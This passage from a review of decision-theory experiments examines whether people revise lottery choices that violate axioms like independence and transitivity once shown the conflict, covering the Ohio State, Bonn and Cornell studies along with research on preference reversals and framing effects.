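People changed their lotteries in 47% of conflicts overall, but this figure depends on how many questions each axiom had. Dominance alone accounts for 41% of the conflicts. If all six axioms counted equally, the figure would be 57%.

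Participants corrected violations of independence, the axiom that Savage and Allais long disputed, less often than violations of most other axioms. One of the three questions testing independence resembles Tversky and Kahneman's problem about a sure $30. Participants chose between $10 for certain and an 80% chance of $13.50, and separately between a 25% chance of $10 and a 20% chance of $13.50. Of the 37 conflicts on this question, participants left 21 unresolved, changed their lottery choices in 11 and dropped the axiom in 4. Humphrey and Kruse found more correction (53%), but the problems and procedures differ too much for a close comparison.

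Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret both kinds of repair as evidence of a mistake, either in the lottery choices or in the choice of axiom. But by this report's definitions, only the 47% are mistakes, and the 13% are intentional violations. The 37% fit neither label, and neither do the people who reread the disease problem and stood by both answers.

Some participants probably left conflicts unresolved because they were tired. In the main experiment, participants left 31% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity for a given axiom and 40% at the last, a difference that could be due to chance. But in a second version, where choosing for oneself instead of following a rule cost $1, the share rose from 33% to 65%. Participants in that version had selected more rules and so faced more conflicts. In a separate ranking task, 46% of participants in the main experiment were willing to give up $1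 to have their revised choices count for at least one axiom, so the rest did not value revision very highly.

Someone who decides that a conflict isn't worth the effort of resolving has not endorsed it. Partly for this reason, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) prefer "improvable" to "mistake" in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, since a shortcut can be sensible even if a person with more time would choose better.

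Nielsen and Rehbeck tested consistency by asking two questions twice, unchanged, which gives a rough measure of how unstable the original answers were. Even participants who had selected the consistency axiom changed their answers more than a quarter of the time. The options were deliberately close, so answers to other questions were probably steadier. Still, some apparent violations of other axioms must have come from people who had no firm preference.

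Nielsen and Rehbeck left out placebo revisions because more screens would have tired participants more. Their control axioms, which are absurd rules, are an imperfect substitute. People changed their lotteries to fit a control axiom in 20% of conflicts, against 47% for a real axiom, and a general willingness to follow rules doesn't explain the difference of 27 percentage points. But people who selected a control axiom may have been more confused than the other participants. Nielsen and Rehbeck therefore looked separately at people who had selected both an axiom and its opposite. These people changed their lotteries in 40% of their conflicts with the axiom and 19% of their conflicts with the opposite, so the difference remained in this group.

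### Independence online

Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran a shorter study with 500 college-educated Americans on the recruitment platform Prolific. It tested only independence and its opposite, using the same three pairs of lottery questions. They simplified the last stage by asking participants whether they still wanted the rule, and whether they wanted to keep their original lotteries or take ones that fit the rule. Participants now had to give an active answer even to keep everything the same.

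Independence was still much more popular than its opposite, by 75% to 25%, but people resolved conflicts with the two rules in nearly the same way:

| Rule | Conflicts | Changed lotteries | Dropped rule | Left both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Its opposite | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% |

In the larger of Nielsen and Rehbeck's two studies, people corrected their lotteries to follow independence no more often than to follow a rule that contradicts it. If they made the corrections because they recognized the force of independence, they should have corrected more often for it. Nielsen and Rehbeck attribute the result partly to less attentive participants, who also selected the opposite rule more often than the students had. Inattention would bring the rates in the two rows closer together, but the study still provides no evidence that independence especially appeals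 to people when they are shown that they violated it.

Participants also took a cognitive reflection test, which consists of short puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. Those who scored below average changed their lottery choices to fit independence in 36% of conflicts and dropped the axiom in 17%. Those who scored above average changed their choices in 27% and dropped the axiom in 30%. People who dropped the axiom took longer before their first click (41 seconds) than those who changed their choices (28 seconds). The extra time could reflect careful thought, confusion or near indifference. Neither result fits the idea that people accept independence once they think harder about it.

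### Checking the result axiom by axiom

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reviewed 86 papers that cite Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment and found that 55 use it as evidence that violations of axioms are mistakes, or that people will correct them. They then reanalyzed the original data and ran a new experiment.

They reproduced every main result exactly, but objected to how Nielsen and Rehbeck had tested them. The 468 conflicts came from at most 110 people, some of whom contributed many more than others, so a test that treats each conflict as independent overstates the evidence. Axioms with several questions also counted for more than branch independence, which had only one question.

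Bayle and colleagues instead calculated a repair rate for each person and each rule. Someone who broke a selected axiom in two of four questions, and changed their lottery choices to fit it in one of those two, had a repair rate of 50%. Across all six axioms together, people still repaired violations of the axioms more often than violations of their opposites. When each axiom was tested separately, the difference was statistically significant only for irrelevant alternatives and transitivity. Under Nielsen and Rehbeck's way of counting, it was also significant for branch independence.

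A non-significant result can mean that there is no difference or too little data to detect one. For consistency, people changed their lotteries in 79% of conflicts with the axiom and 43% of conflicts with its opposite, but the second figure comes from only seven conflicts. Branch independence has the same problem, with only eight such conflicts. These samples are too small to support Bayle and colleagues' conclusion that people do not regard violations of these axioms as mistakes. The conclusion is better supported for independence, where the online study had hundreds of conflicts of each kind.

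The positive result for transitivity has a weakness too. Of the 41 conflicts, 32 came from a single set of six questions, in which participants chose between one lottery and sure amounts from $14 to $16.50. Someone who takes $14.50 over the lottery but then takes the lottery over $15 has chosen inconsistently if more money is better. That slip is easy to spot. But Nielsen and Rehbeck did not ask anyone to reconcile the opposite of transitivity with these questions, because they could not explain how to make a whole list of prices intransitive. The comparison between transitivity and its opposite therefore mostly compares different lottery questions.

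Bayle and colleagues chose irrelevant alternatives for their new experiment because it had enough conflicts on both sides. In March 2025 they recruited 451 Americans on Prolific. They also changed most of the lotteries. In the original, participants chose between black and gray only once, and Nielsen and Rehbeck compared that answer with choices from four sets of three lotteries, so one answer could create several conflicts. In the new version, each possible conflict had its own pair of lotteries.

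The difference between the axiom and its opposite appeared again, but it was much smaller:

| | Students in the original experiment | New online participants |
|---|---|---|
| Selected the axiom | 83% | 78% |
| Selected its opposite | 12% | 51% |
| Average repair rate for the axiom | 71% | 21% |
| Average repair rate for the opposite | 17% | 7% |

About half of the new participants (51%) selected a rule that was meant to be absurd, while 78% selected the axiom it contradicts. At least 29% must therefore have selected both, which suggests that many had not understood one or the other. The new experiment confirms that people repair more violations of this axiom than of its opposite. But even for the axiom with the best evidence, the average participant who had selected it and broken it changed their lottery choices to fit it in only about a fifth of cases.

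### Too complicated, or rejected?

Bayle and colleagues suggest that people correct violations when the axiom is simple enough to see what went wrong. Nielsen and Rehbeck's pictures of dominance, independence and branch independence all involved mixtures of lotteries, which people are worse at evaluating than simple lotteries. Independence of irrelevant alternatives, transitivity and consistency don't involve mixtures. On this account, a person can approve of independence in general, see that the experimenter thinks their choice conflicts with it, and still not understand why.

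Some of the data don't fit this explanation. Consistency is the simplest axiom, yet the reanalysis found no significant difference between it and its opposite, though seven conflicts are too few to count heavily against the explanation. People also broke consistency more often than branch independence, which should have been harder to follow. The lotteries also varied in ways unrelated to the axioms' complexity. In two of the transitivity problems, one lottery had a clearly higher average payoff, so any violation was probably careless, whereas the options in the consistency problems were close enough that a person could reasonably waver between them.

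Bayle and colleagues also write that violations of independence probably mean that people reject the axiom. This is hard to reconcile with their complexity explanation, because someone who cannot see that a choice breaks a rule has not rejected the rule. The original students dropped independence in only 16% of conflicts and kept both the axiom and their choices in 47%, which looks more like confusion, fatigue or a tolerance for inconsistency than rejection.

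The results of the reflection test suggest that both accounts may be right about different people. In the online study, participants with higher scores were less likely to leave a conflict with the independence axiom unresolved, as the complexity account predicts. But when they resolved a conflict, they were about as likely to give up the axiom as to change their lottery choices. Difficulty may explain many of the unresolved conflicts, but some of the people who understood the problem best rejected the axiom.

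### Lotteries that show a reason to break the axiom

Fabian Herweg and three other economists found nearly the opposite in an experiment at the University of Bonn in November 2022, reported in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*. They kept the original's three stages but thought that several of its features had favored the axioms.

Their first concern was that the control axioms may have made the real axioms look better by comparison. They also repeat an objection from the economists Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball that stating axioms as simple abstract rules puts pressure on participants to endorse them, with no pressure to reject them. The Bonn participants therefore saw only four axioms, all plausible: dominance, transitivity, consistency and branch independence. The experimenters called them "choice assistants" instead of rules, partly because they worried that German students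 would read "rule" as meaning a regulation they were supposed to obey.

The second change concerned the lotteries. Each lottery assigned a prize to every number from 1 to 100, and participants could see what both options would pay for the same number. One of the two dominance problems looked like this:

| | Numbers 1–18 | Numbers 19–38 | Numbers 39–80 | Numbers 81–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery A | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
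| Lottery B | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries give a 20% chance of €30, but A gives a 42% chance of €9 and B only 38%, so A dominates B. Yet someone who picks A and sees a number above 80 gets nothing and knows that B would have paid €30. A person who wants to avoid regretting their choice in this way has a reason, good or bad, to pick B.

The consistency problems used the same idea, which made the axiom more demanding than Nielsen and Rehbeck's version. Herweg and colleagues moved a prize to different numbers without changing its odds, rather than repeating a question. Hagen made the same move against Savage's ticket table. People who care only about prizes and odds should answer the same way both times, but concern about regret could lead others to answer differently.

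The last stage also worked differently. Everyone reviewed all their choices, including those with no conflict, and saw every choice related to an axiom together, so a person who had broken an axiom twice could treat that as evidence about whether they really liked the axiom. The screen showed which option the choice assistant would have picked, without describing anything as inconsistent. To change an answer, participants had to click a button marked "Make Changes".

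### Seventy percent of what?

The main results come from 237 participants. With four axioms each, they produced 948 patterns, each of which covers one person's original choices, revised choices and final opinion of one axiom. In 561 of these (59%), the person never broke the axiom. Another 240 (25%) were violations that Herweg and colleagues considered clear-cut:

- In 73, the person broke the axiom at first, then changed the lotteries to obey it and endorsed it at the end. These are mistakes.
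- In 167, the person broke the axiom, went on breaking it and did not endorse it at the end. These are intentional violations.

The headline figure of 70% intentional violations (167 out of 240) excludes 147 patterns that were harder to interpret, such as those of people who endorsed an axiom but kept breaking it.

Herweg and colleagues also report how many participants broke each axiom, and those rates imply 380 patterns with an original violation. Of these, 44% were intentional, 19% were mistakes and 37% were neither. Intentional violations still outnumber mistakes by more than two to one, but they make up less than half of the total. The share that was neither is as large as the share of conflicts that Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants left unresolved.

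Most participants did not reject the axioms as a whole either. Herweg and colleagues classified 55 of the 237 participants (23%) as intentional violators, meaning they broke at least one axiom on purpose and none by mistake. This group was 52% of the people they could classify, but they could classify fewer than half of the participants.

Revisions by people who had no conflict work as placebos. The published rates imply that only 7 of the 568 patterns without a violation ended as violations. So people did not change their answers at random just because they could, although this count would miss anyone who changed several choices and stayed consistent. It also suggests that few of the 73 corrections were accidental. Having to click a button may have contributed to this stability, and the same inertia would have kept some violations in place.

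### Which violators to count

Nielsen and Rehbeck offered a revision only to people who had selected an axiom and then broken it. Humphrey and Kruse objected that this leaves out the people most likely to be violating the axiom on purpose, namely those who never wanted to follow it. Herweg and colleagues agreed and counted everyone. They then repeated the analysis with only the people who had endorsed the axiom at the start:

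| Axiom | Endorsed at the start | Mistakes | Intentional | Intentional share | Intentional share among initial endorsers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 83% | 41 | 34 | 45% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 68% | 11 | 30 | 73% | 43% |
| Consistency | 54% | 15 | 45 | 75% | 45% |
| Branch independence | 40% | 6 | 58 | 91% | 63% |

The share of violations that are intentional falls by about 30 percentage points for every axiom. Among people who initially endorsed the axiom, mistakes clearly outnumber intentional violations only for dominance. For the other three axioms, the difference could be due to chance.

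Both ways of counting are biased. Starting with people who endorsed the axiom leaves out anyone who rejected it from the start, so it can't estimate how common rejection is. Counting everyone treats "I would rather choose for myself" as a rejection, but someone who likes the axiom and expects to follow it without help could give the same answer. That person could then break the axiom by accident, either not notice or not bother to click the button, and be counted as an intentional violator.

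Herweg and colleagues considered whether fatigue explains their result. They reply that people with intentional violations changed their opinion of the axiom in 29% of cases, compared with 3% for people who had made mistakes. Someone who withdraws support for an axiom after looking at their own choices has clearly done more than skip a screen. But in the other 71% of intentional violations, people ended with the same opinion of the axiom they started with, and most of them could have done so by changing nothing.

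The counting method matters less in Nielsen and Rehbeck's Ohio State data, where even the count most favorable to Allais would not match the Bonn result. Participants who hadn't selected an axiom broke it about 70 times in total. If all of those violations were intentional, adding the 59 cases in which people dropped an axiom would give about 130 intentional violations, compared with 218 cases in which people changed their lotteries. Intentional violations would then make up only about 37% of the combined total.

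### Differences between the two experiments

Herweg and colleagues also tested the effect of format by giving 112 more people the same lottery problems in Nielsen and Rehbeck's format, which lists prizes and odds without showing what the two lotteries pay for the same number. The share of clear-cut violations that were intentional hardly changed, at 83% for transitivity, 71% for consistency and 87% for branch independence. Making regret visible therefore does not explain why people stood by their violations of these axioms.

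By contrast, none of the 112 participants violated dominance in the plain format, where it was obvious which lottery was better. People accept the axiom in practice when they can easily see that one lottery dominates another. The Ohio State students who left half of their dominance conflicts unresolved therefore probably did so because they did not see how the rule applied, not because they preferred the worse lottery on reflection.

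The remaining differences changed together:

| Feature | Ohio State | Bonn | Tested separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violators counted | Those who had selected the axiom | All | Yes, with a large effect |
| Lottery format | Prizes and odds | Prizes for each number | Yes, with little effect except on dominance |
| Other rules shown | Opposites and distractors | None | No |
| Pictures of the axioms | Often with mixtures | New, except for transitivity | No |
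| Lottery problems | Many invite misreading | Chosen to provoke regret | No |
| Revisions | Conflicts only, one by one | All choices, grouped by axiom | No |
| Wording | "Rule", with conflicts pointed out | "Choice assistant", without calling choices inconsistent | No |

The results could depend heavily on the choice of lottery problems. Herweg and colleagues compare some of Nielsen and Rehbeck's lotteries to optical illusions, which people naturally correct once they see them properly. For their own experiment, Herweg and colleagues used problems that gave people a reason to break the axiom, and they chose axioms for which such problems exist. Each experiment may therefore have found the kind of violation it was designed to produce. Neither sample of problems represents the decisions people usually face, so neither 47% nor 70% estimates how often violations in general are mistakes or intentional.

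Initial support for the four axioms that both experiments tested averaged 85% at Ohio State and 61% in Bonn. Both experiments used the same picture for transitivity, yet support for it fell from 83% to 68%, so new pictures cannot explain that part of the drop. It might be due to the absence of absurd rules, the new wording, the added examples about ice cream, or a difference between American and German students. Support for branch independence fell much further, from 82% to 40%, but its picture had also changed. Bonn participants saw an identical payout x become a different payout y, whereas Ohio State participants had seen mixtures of unspecified lotteries. Some of the Ohio State students may have endorsed a diagram they did not fully understand. Neither team showed the absurd rules to a random half of participants while keeping everything else the same, which would show how much those rules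 contributed.

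## The same gamble shown in two forms side by side

At Ohio State and in Bonn, participants had to judge an abstract rule, and some of them probably misunderstood the picture illustrating it. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, left out the rule. They showed people two versions of a gamble with the answer they had given to each, and asked whether the answers should match. They were interested because good advice about retirement savings depends on how much risk a saver wants to take, and a measure of that is of little use if it changes with how the question is presented.

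The participants were 596 Cornell students with an average age of 21. Of these, 237 repeated the whole procedure two to four weeks later. Participants earned a flat $40.25 per session because the choices were hypothetical. Each amount stood for what they could spend every year from age 65, with no other income.

### One decision, two drawings

Every gamble came from the same decision tree. At age 35 a saver picks A, a safe investment, or B, a risky one. B then rises or falls in value with equal probability, and at 50 the saver chooses again. One of the ten sets of amounts looked like this:

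- A pays $100,000 a year for certain.
- If B has fallen, the saver picks C, a certain $72,000, or D, an even chance of $108,000 or $52,000.
- If B has risen, the saver picks E, a certain $150,000, or F, an even chance of $225,000 or $108,000.

A string of letters describes a complete plan. BDE and BDF both involve taking the risky investment and gambling again if it falls. They differ only if it rises, when BDE takes the certain $150,000 and BDF gambles. One screen drew the two plans in stages, with a first fork for the rise or fall and further forks after it. Another multiplied the probabilities and drew each plan as a single gamble:

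| Plan | $225,000 | $150,000 | $108,000 | $52,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDE | – | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| BDF | 25% | – | 50% | 25% |

Both drawings show the same final amounts and odds, but the staged version makes it easy to see that the plans differ at only one fork. In the single-stage version that fork disappears, and the two routes to $108,000 under BDF merge into one 50% chance. One of the two plans was chosen by 25% of the students in the staged version and 43% in the single-stage version.

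Reduction of compound lotteries is the axiom that connects these drawings, and under it a person should choose the same way in both. Benjamin and colleagues used seven kinds of drawing and numbered them so that each neighboring pair tested one axiom, though not all participants saw them in that order. These six axioms, together with transitivity and two technical assumptions, imply expected utility theory. In effect, Benjamin and colleagues split independence into axioms simple enough to grasp by looking at two drawings.

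### Asking whether the answers should match

After 37 choices, participants began to see pairs of their own answers. For each pair, they agreed with either "It makes sense to have different choices" or "It makes sense to have the same choice in both questions." Those who wanted the same choice then said which option they preferred, but they could still change their minds and keep both answers, or switch both. Everyone gave a reason at the end.

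This procedure separates two decisions that other experiments combine. A person first decides whether consistency matters in this case, then decides which answer to give up. At Ohio State, by contrast, the screen showed participants which lottery their rule would have picked.

About half of the pairs were placebo revisions, in which the two answers already agreed. The 237 returning students made conflicting answers consistent 46.0% of the time, but made agreeing answers inconsistent only 1.9% of the time. Someone clicking at random would have made half of the placebo pairs inconsistent, so the students were clearly reading the screens.

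The gap of 44 percentage points still overstates the effect of reflection, because people whose answers conflicted were probably less sure of them to begin with. The screens also differed in wording. Conflict screens told participants that they had chosen one option in one question "but" the other in another. Benjamin and colleagues later regretted using "but" because it hinted that something was wrong, and they recommended "and" instead. They also suspected that labeling an option BDE on both screens hinted that participants should treat it the same way both times.

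### What changed over two sessions

Each session had two rounds of conflicts between drawings, each followed by a round of intransitive cycles. The table gives the share of possible inconsistencies that the 237 students showed at the start of the first session and at the end of the second.

| Axiom | What should make no difference | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance of background counterfactuals | Whether the screen also shows, in gray, branches that did not happen | 12.9% | 3.8% |
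| Simple actions = state-contingent actions | Whether the person decides on reaching a fork or in advance | 12.3% | 6.1% |
| Irrelevance of counterfactual choices | Whether the person also made the earlier choice between A and B | 13.9% | 14.2% |
| Shift from nodewise to pairwise | Whether the person builds a plan fork by fork or compares whole plans | 24.1% | 11.0% |
| Complete strategies = implied lotteries | Whether plans appear with their decision points or only as chances and payoffs | 22.1% | 8.1% |
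| Reduction of compound lotteries | Whether the chances appear in stages or multiplied out | 26.1% | 8.9% |
| All | | 22.4% | 8.4% |

Random answers would have produced an inconsistency rate of about 50%. Most choices belonged to several pairs, so carelessly fixing one conflict could create another. People therefore couldn't have produced the decline simply by changing answers until the questions stopped. Part of the decline lasted between sessions. The overall rate was 22.4% originally, 11.0% at the end of the first session and 15.1% at the start of the second. By the end, a third of the students had no inconsistencies left, while 15% had more than five.

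Intransitive cycles fell further, from 38.1% of those possible to 5.3%, partly because of the procedure. Participants who had a cycle could either rank the options from best to worst, which eliminated the cycle, or tick a box refusing to. They provided a ranking 73% of the time. The most common reason for refusing was that they didn't know what they preferred (46%). Participants claimed that the cycle was real in only 20% of refusals, although more than half of the students had said at the start that they could imagine having such preferences about some choices.

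### The reasons people gave

Students who revised conflicting choices mostly said they had made a mistake at first (46%) or that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted (38%). Another 9% said they liked the options equally. Fewer than 1% said they were doing what the experimenters wanted, though people are unlikely to report this motive accurately.

Benjamin and colleagues count the first two reasons as support for the axiom, but the second is more ambiguous. A student who says the questions changed what they wanted may have discovered a preference they already had, or may have formed a new one during an hour of unfamiliar questions about life after 65.

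Among students who left a conflict in place, 57% said that the two situations were different enough to justify different choices, and 25% said that they were indifferent. Combined with the revision rate, these figures imply that roughly 46% of all confrontations ended in a correction, so those violations were mistakes. About 31% were intentional, because the person kept both answers and said why they should differ. The remaining 23% were neither. The share of mistakes is close to Ohio State's 47%, and the share of intentional violations falls between Ohio State's 13% and Bonn's 44%. But a conflict that someone declined to resolve came up again in later rounds and was counted each time, so the share of conflicts that people eventually resolved was higher than 46%.

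### Which answer gave way

An adviser who wanted to avoid putting every client through two long sessions could use a single drawing of the gamble, if one produced first answers close to those people settle on after reflection. Benjamin and colleagues looked for such a drawing and found none. They were surprised that people didn't even tend to move toward the answers they had given in the simpler-looking drawings. Multiplying out the probabilities makes a gamble easier to read, but the students did not treat their answers to that version as the correct ones.

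As students revised their choices, the share who took the riskier option at a fork rose by about 0.4 percentage points per round. But a statistical model of the same data showed no systematic change in average risk aversion.

The two findings are compatible if students' early answers contained many errors. Economists measure relative risk aversion on a scale where higher numbers mean more caution. With the amounts listed earlier, someone at about 1.6 would be roughly indifferent at every fork, and the threshold was at least as high for every other set of amounts. The model's estimate for the typical student was about 0.7. Without errors, such a student would take the riskier option every time, so any error would be a cautious choice. As the variance of the errors fell by about 70%, risky choices became more common although the underlying attitude to risk stayed the same. This explanation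 depends on the model, which assumes that people's real preferences obey expected utility theory and so treats every departure from it as an error.

Comparing the sessions gives a test that doesn't need this assumption. If reflection brings people closer to settled preferences, their final answers in the two sessions should agree more often than their first answers did. Among students who saw the same amounts both times, agreement rose from 72.5% for first answers to 77.7% for final answers, a modest increase compared with the large fall in inconsistency. When these students repeated the process a few weeks later, more than a fifth of their final choices differed from those in the first session.

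### The option already turned down

Only one axiom, the irrelevance of counterfactual choices, gained no support. Its violation rate rose from 13.9% to 17.2% over the first session and finished at 14.2%. In their introduction, Benjamin and colleagues name the exception as the irrelevance of background counterfactuals, but their results show that violations of that axiom fell sharply.

Suppose the risky investment has fallen, and the saver must choose between a certain $72,000 and an even chance of $108,000 or $52,000. One version presents only this choice, while in the other the saver has already turned down a certain $100,000 to reach it. Under the axiom, the lost $100,000 should make no difference, because it cannot be recovered. But a person may well compare the remaining options with the $100,000, so that the certain $72,000 looks like a loss and only the gamble offers a chance to come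 out ahead. Someone else might instead feel that, having gambled away a good income once, they should not do it again. In their first draft, Benjamin and colleagues connected the axiom with anticipated regret, the motive that the Bonn lotteries were designed to provoke.

Students came to agree with the background axiom that branches they had missed by chance should not affect them, but they did not come to agree that the same holds for an option they had rejected themselves. Because the procedure nudged people toward matching answers, any conflict that remained is more likely to reflect a real concern.

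Some of the students may have had a considered reason, but many were probably just unsure. Benjamin and colleagues tested a model in which giving up the certain income makes people bolder, but about as many students became more cautious as became bolder. Students who kept this kind of conflict were no more likely than students overall to say that the situations really differed (56% against 57%). Their answers in the full decision tree, where the certain income was on offer, were also no more consistent across sessions at the end than at the beginning.

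If the concern is real, it could help explain why independence has done badly in other experiments. If the technical assumptions hold, a person who shows the Allais pattern on reflection must reject at least one of the pieces from which expected utility theory follows. This piece is a plausible candidate because the Allais pattern also involves giving up a guaranteed prize. But Benjamin and colleagues never gave their students the Allais problem, so this is a guess.

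### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

In the Cornell experiment, people did the same thing twice, choosing between two plans. Conflicts also arise when people express a preference in two different ways. In a preference reversal, someone chooses one bet over another but puts a higher price on the bet they turned down. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, used pairs such as this:

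- The safer bet: a 99% chance to win $4 and a 1% chance to lose $1.
- The long shot: a 33% chance to win $16 and a 67% chance to lose $2.

On average the two bets pay almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94. In their first experiment, 173 students chose between the bets in six such pairs and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. In 42.5% of cases they chose the safer bet but asked more for the long shot, and they did the reverse in only 3.1%. Carelessness would have produced a much more even split between the two kinds of reversal. Students who reversed had reported preferences as strong as those of students who didn't, so indifference doesn't explain the reversals either.

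Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people use different methods to price bets and to choose between them. When pricing an attractive bet, a person starts from the prize and adjusts downward for the odds, usually too little. This hardly affects the price of the safer bet, which nearly always pays its prize, but it inflates the price of the long shot. When choosing, people can compare the odds directly and have no such starting point.

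In a third experiment, 14 students played the bets for money. They made each choice and set each price three times, and before the last round the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers and urged them to reconsider. Eleven still reversed at least once. In interviews, the experimenter pointed out the inconsistency to each of them and, if that had no effect, called it irrational. The experimenter then explained to anyone still unmoved how their answers would let someone take money from them. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed one after the money argument, and two refused to change any.

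Nine of the eleven students changed their minds, but under pressure like that, this is weak evidence of what they would have concluded by themselves. Their comments are more useful. One realized that he had ignored the odds and looked only at the points when setting a price, which sounds like a mistake. Another said he had used two different models, neither quite accurate but both good enough for betting, and that he wouldn't change his answers.

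Lichtenstein and Slovic also released a transcript of an interview with one of the two who refused. He had chosen a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 points over an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600, but he priced the safer bet at 400 and the long shot at 550. The interviewer took him through a series of trades in which he would pay 550 points for the long shot, swap it for the safer bet, which he preferred, and sell that for 401. This would leave him 149 points poorer with neither bet, and the interviewer could then repeat the trades.

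He agreed at once that his answers were inconsistent and accepted the argument for consistency, but he kept all his answers because he could not find an honest way to change them. He was sure he would be happier playing the safer bet, but he couldn't price it above 400 points, the most it could pay. He would not really sell the long shot for 399, so cutting its price to that would be "just to make myself look rational."

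### Both tasks at once

In an interview, people face an experimenter's authority as well as the conflict in their choices. In *Are preference reversals reduced when made explicit?*, Ordóñez, Mellers and colleagues (1995) removed the interviewer and had people do two tasks for each pair of gambles before moving on to the next pair. When people could see both responses and had no money at stake, reversals became only slightly less common.

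A second group could play a gamble for real money. If a participant's two responses to a randomly selected pair agreed, they played the gamble they preferred; otherwise, the experimenter picked for them. In this group, systematic reversals disappeared in two of the three combinations of tasks, but persisted at a lower rate between selling prices and attractiveness ratings.

An earlier study by Mellers, Chang and colleagues, *Preferences, Prices, and Ratings in Risky Decision Making*, reported that reversals persisted even when people had a financial reason to rank the gambles identically. People seemed to need both a reason to be consistent and a convenient way to check. But a reward for consistency doesn't reveal which response a person believes in. Ordóñez and colleagues report that the rankings from the two tasks appeared to merge, as one would expect if people adjusted both responses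 until they agreed.

People can also price and choose inconsistently when they review both decisions together and real money is involved. In 2010 William Harbaugh, Kate Krause and Lise Vesterlund asked people to price gambles and to choose between each gamble and its average payoff for certain. The prices followed a well-known pattern of overpaying for small chances of a gain and underpaying for large ones, while the choices looked nearly random. The difference remained when participants could review both decisions together. If someone hardly cares whether they get a gamble or its average payoff, either choice is consistent with almost any price, so they have little to correct when they see the two together.

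### Taking money from people who reverse

The interviewer's imaginary trades are known as a money pump, a series of exchanges that a person accepts one by one and ends up poorer. Some experimenters have carried out such trades. *Preference reversal and arbitrage* (Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien, 1985) was an early study of them. Chu and Chu compelled participants whose choices and prices conflicted to make the losing trades (*The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, 1990). According to Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, those participants quickly learned to give answers that nobody could exploit, and kept doing so with new pairs of bets (*Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, 2007).

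Loomes and colleagues also describe two later studies by Todd Cherry, Jason Shogren and others. In the first, the lesson carried over to hypothetical questions where the prize was an experience such as seeing a grizzly bear. The main effect was that people lowered their prices for long shots. In the second, people learned the lesson from made-up examples without losing any money.

People therefore tended to resolve these conflicts in one direction, unlike the conflicts between drawings at Cornell. This also fits Lichtenstein and Slovic's account, in which the mistake was in the long shot's price. But a money pump would work equally well on someone whose price was right and whose choice was wrong, and lowering a price is an easy way to stop the losses. In the second study, people also lowered their prices for unlikely prizes shown on their own, where there was no conflict to resolve. They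 may have learned to price long shots better or become wary of them.

Loomes and colleagues doubt that people get such lessons in ordinary life, where transparent money pumps are rare outside confidence tricks. In their experiment, participants traded repeatedly in markets where nobody exploited their inconsistencies. The gap between what people would pay for a lottery and what they would accept to sell it shrank with experience, but preference reversals did not decrease.

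### Why some conflicts survive being seen

Showing people both of their answers helps most when they had not noticed that the two descriptions present the same choice. This was often true of the staged and single-stage gambles. Students chose between the same two plans in both versions, and once they recognized this, they could give the same answer to both. They still had to decide which answer to give, and the drawings did not help with that, but either would make their choices consistent.

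Seeing a conflict between two answers is not enough to resolve it when the answers come from different methods. The student in the transcript fully understood his conflict. When he reconsidered the price of the long shot, he reasoned that a chance of about one in three made it worth about a third of the prize. When he went back to the choice, he thought about being a sure winner. The display showed him that his answers clashed, but it gave him no way of weighing points against odds that he trusted more than the two he already had. Changing the task may work better than displaying the conflict. Cox and Grether (1993), in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, found fewer reversals with choice tasks than with pricing tasks, both in markets and when people decided alone.

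Showing two situations side by side can even strengthen the conflict between people's choices if they think the difference between the situations matters. A saver who sees the certain $100,000 on only one screen sees a difference that might justify answering differently.

### Hypothetical money and student participants

The Cornell students' choices were hypothetical, so they had no financial reason to think hard or to resist a hint. Benjamin and colleagues could not have paid out retirement incomes, and they argue that small real gambles would have mainly measured people's dislike of small losses. But Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz, in *Preference Reversals*, reanalyzed earlier experiments and found that people's choices between gambles agreed better with the prices they put on them when they had a financial reason to answer truthfully. With such incentives, stable preferences plus random error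 could explain the data. Some of the inconsistency that the Cornell students later removed might therefore never have appeared if the money had been real, and their revision rate can't be applied to decisions with real consequences.

The students were also unusual savers. They had passed a quiz on the instructions, dealt only with chances of 25% and 50%, and were imagining a period of life more than 40 years away. Older people with actual savings might revise less because they hold firmer views, or revise more because they understand the stakes better. The finding about average risk aversion is especially hard to generalize. These students were so tolerant of risk that, according to the model, removing their errors could only make them seem more tolerant. Among more cautious people, the same errors would sometimes produce overly risky choices, and reconsidering could lead them to invest more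 cautiously.

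## Gain and loss wordings and moral dilemmas seen together

Recognizing that the disease problem's two wordings are equivalent takes only a subtraction, which is easier than the Cornell students' task of recognizing one gamble in two drawings. But Deborah Frisch pointed out that the term "framing effect" assumes participants would agree the two versions are the same, and that researchers had not tested this. In a study published in 1993, she gave each participant both versions of several framing problems, then asked whether the two should be treated alike and why.

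Frisch asked people whether their answers to the two versions should match. Some who had answered differently agreed that they should have answered alike, which Frisch called a true framing effect. Others said that the situations really differ and stood by both answers. A count of reversals would combine these two groups. Frisch's question separates them, but it doesn't show which answer a person would give up, and neither do most later studies of gain and loss wordings.

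### How many people contradict themselves

LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003), in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, gave 292 Princeton students both wordings of the disease problem about 50 minutes apart, with unrelated tasks in between and new names for the programs. The students also voted twice in an imaginary election between two candidates. The candidates' policies stayed the same, but the wording changed which one represented the status quo. Half the students saw each wording first.

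| | Disease problem | Election |
|---|---|---|
| Same choice both times | 72% | 62% |
| Different choices, in the expected direction | 21% | 22% |
| Different choices, in the opposite direction | 7% | 16% |
| Gap between wordings, first answers only | 32 points | 16 points |
| Gap between wordings, both answers | 14 points | 5 points |

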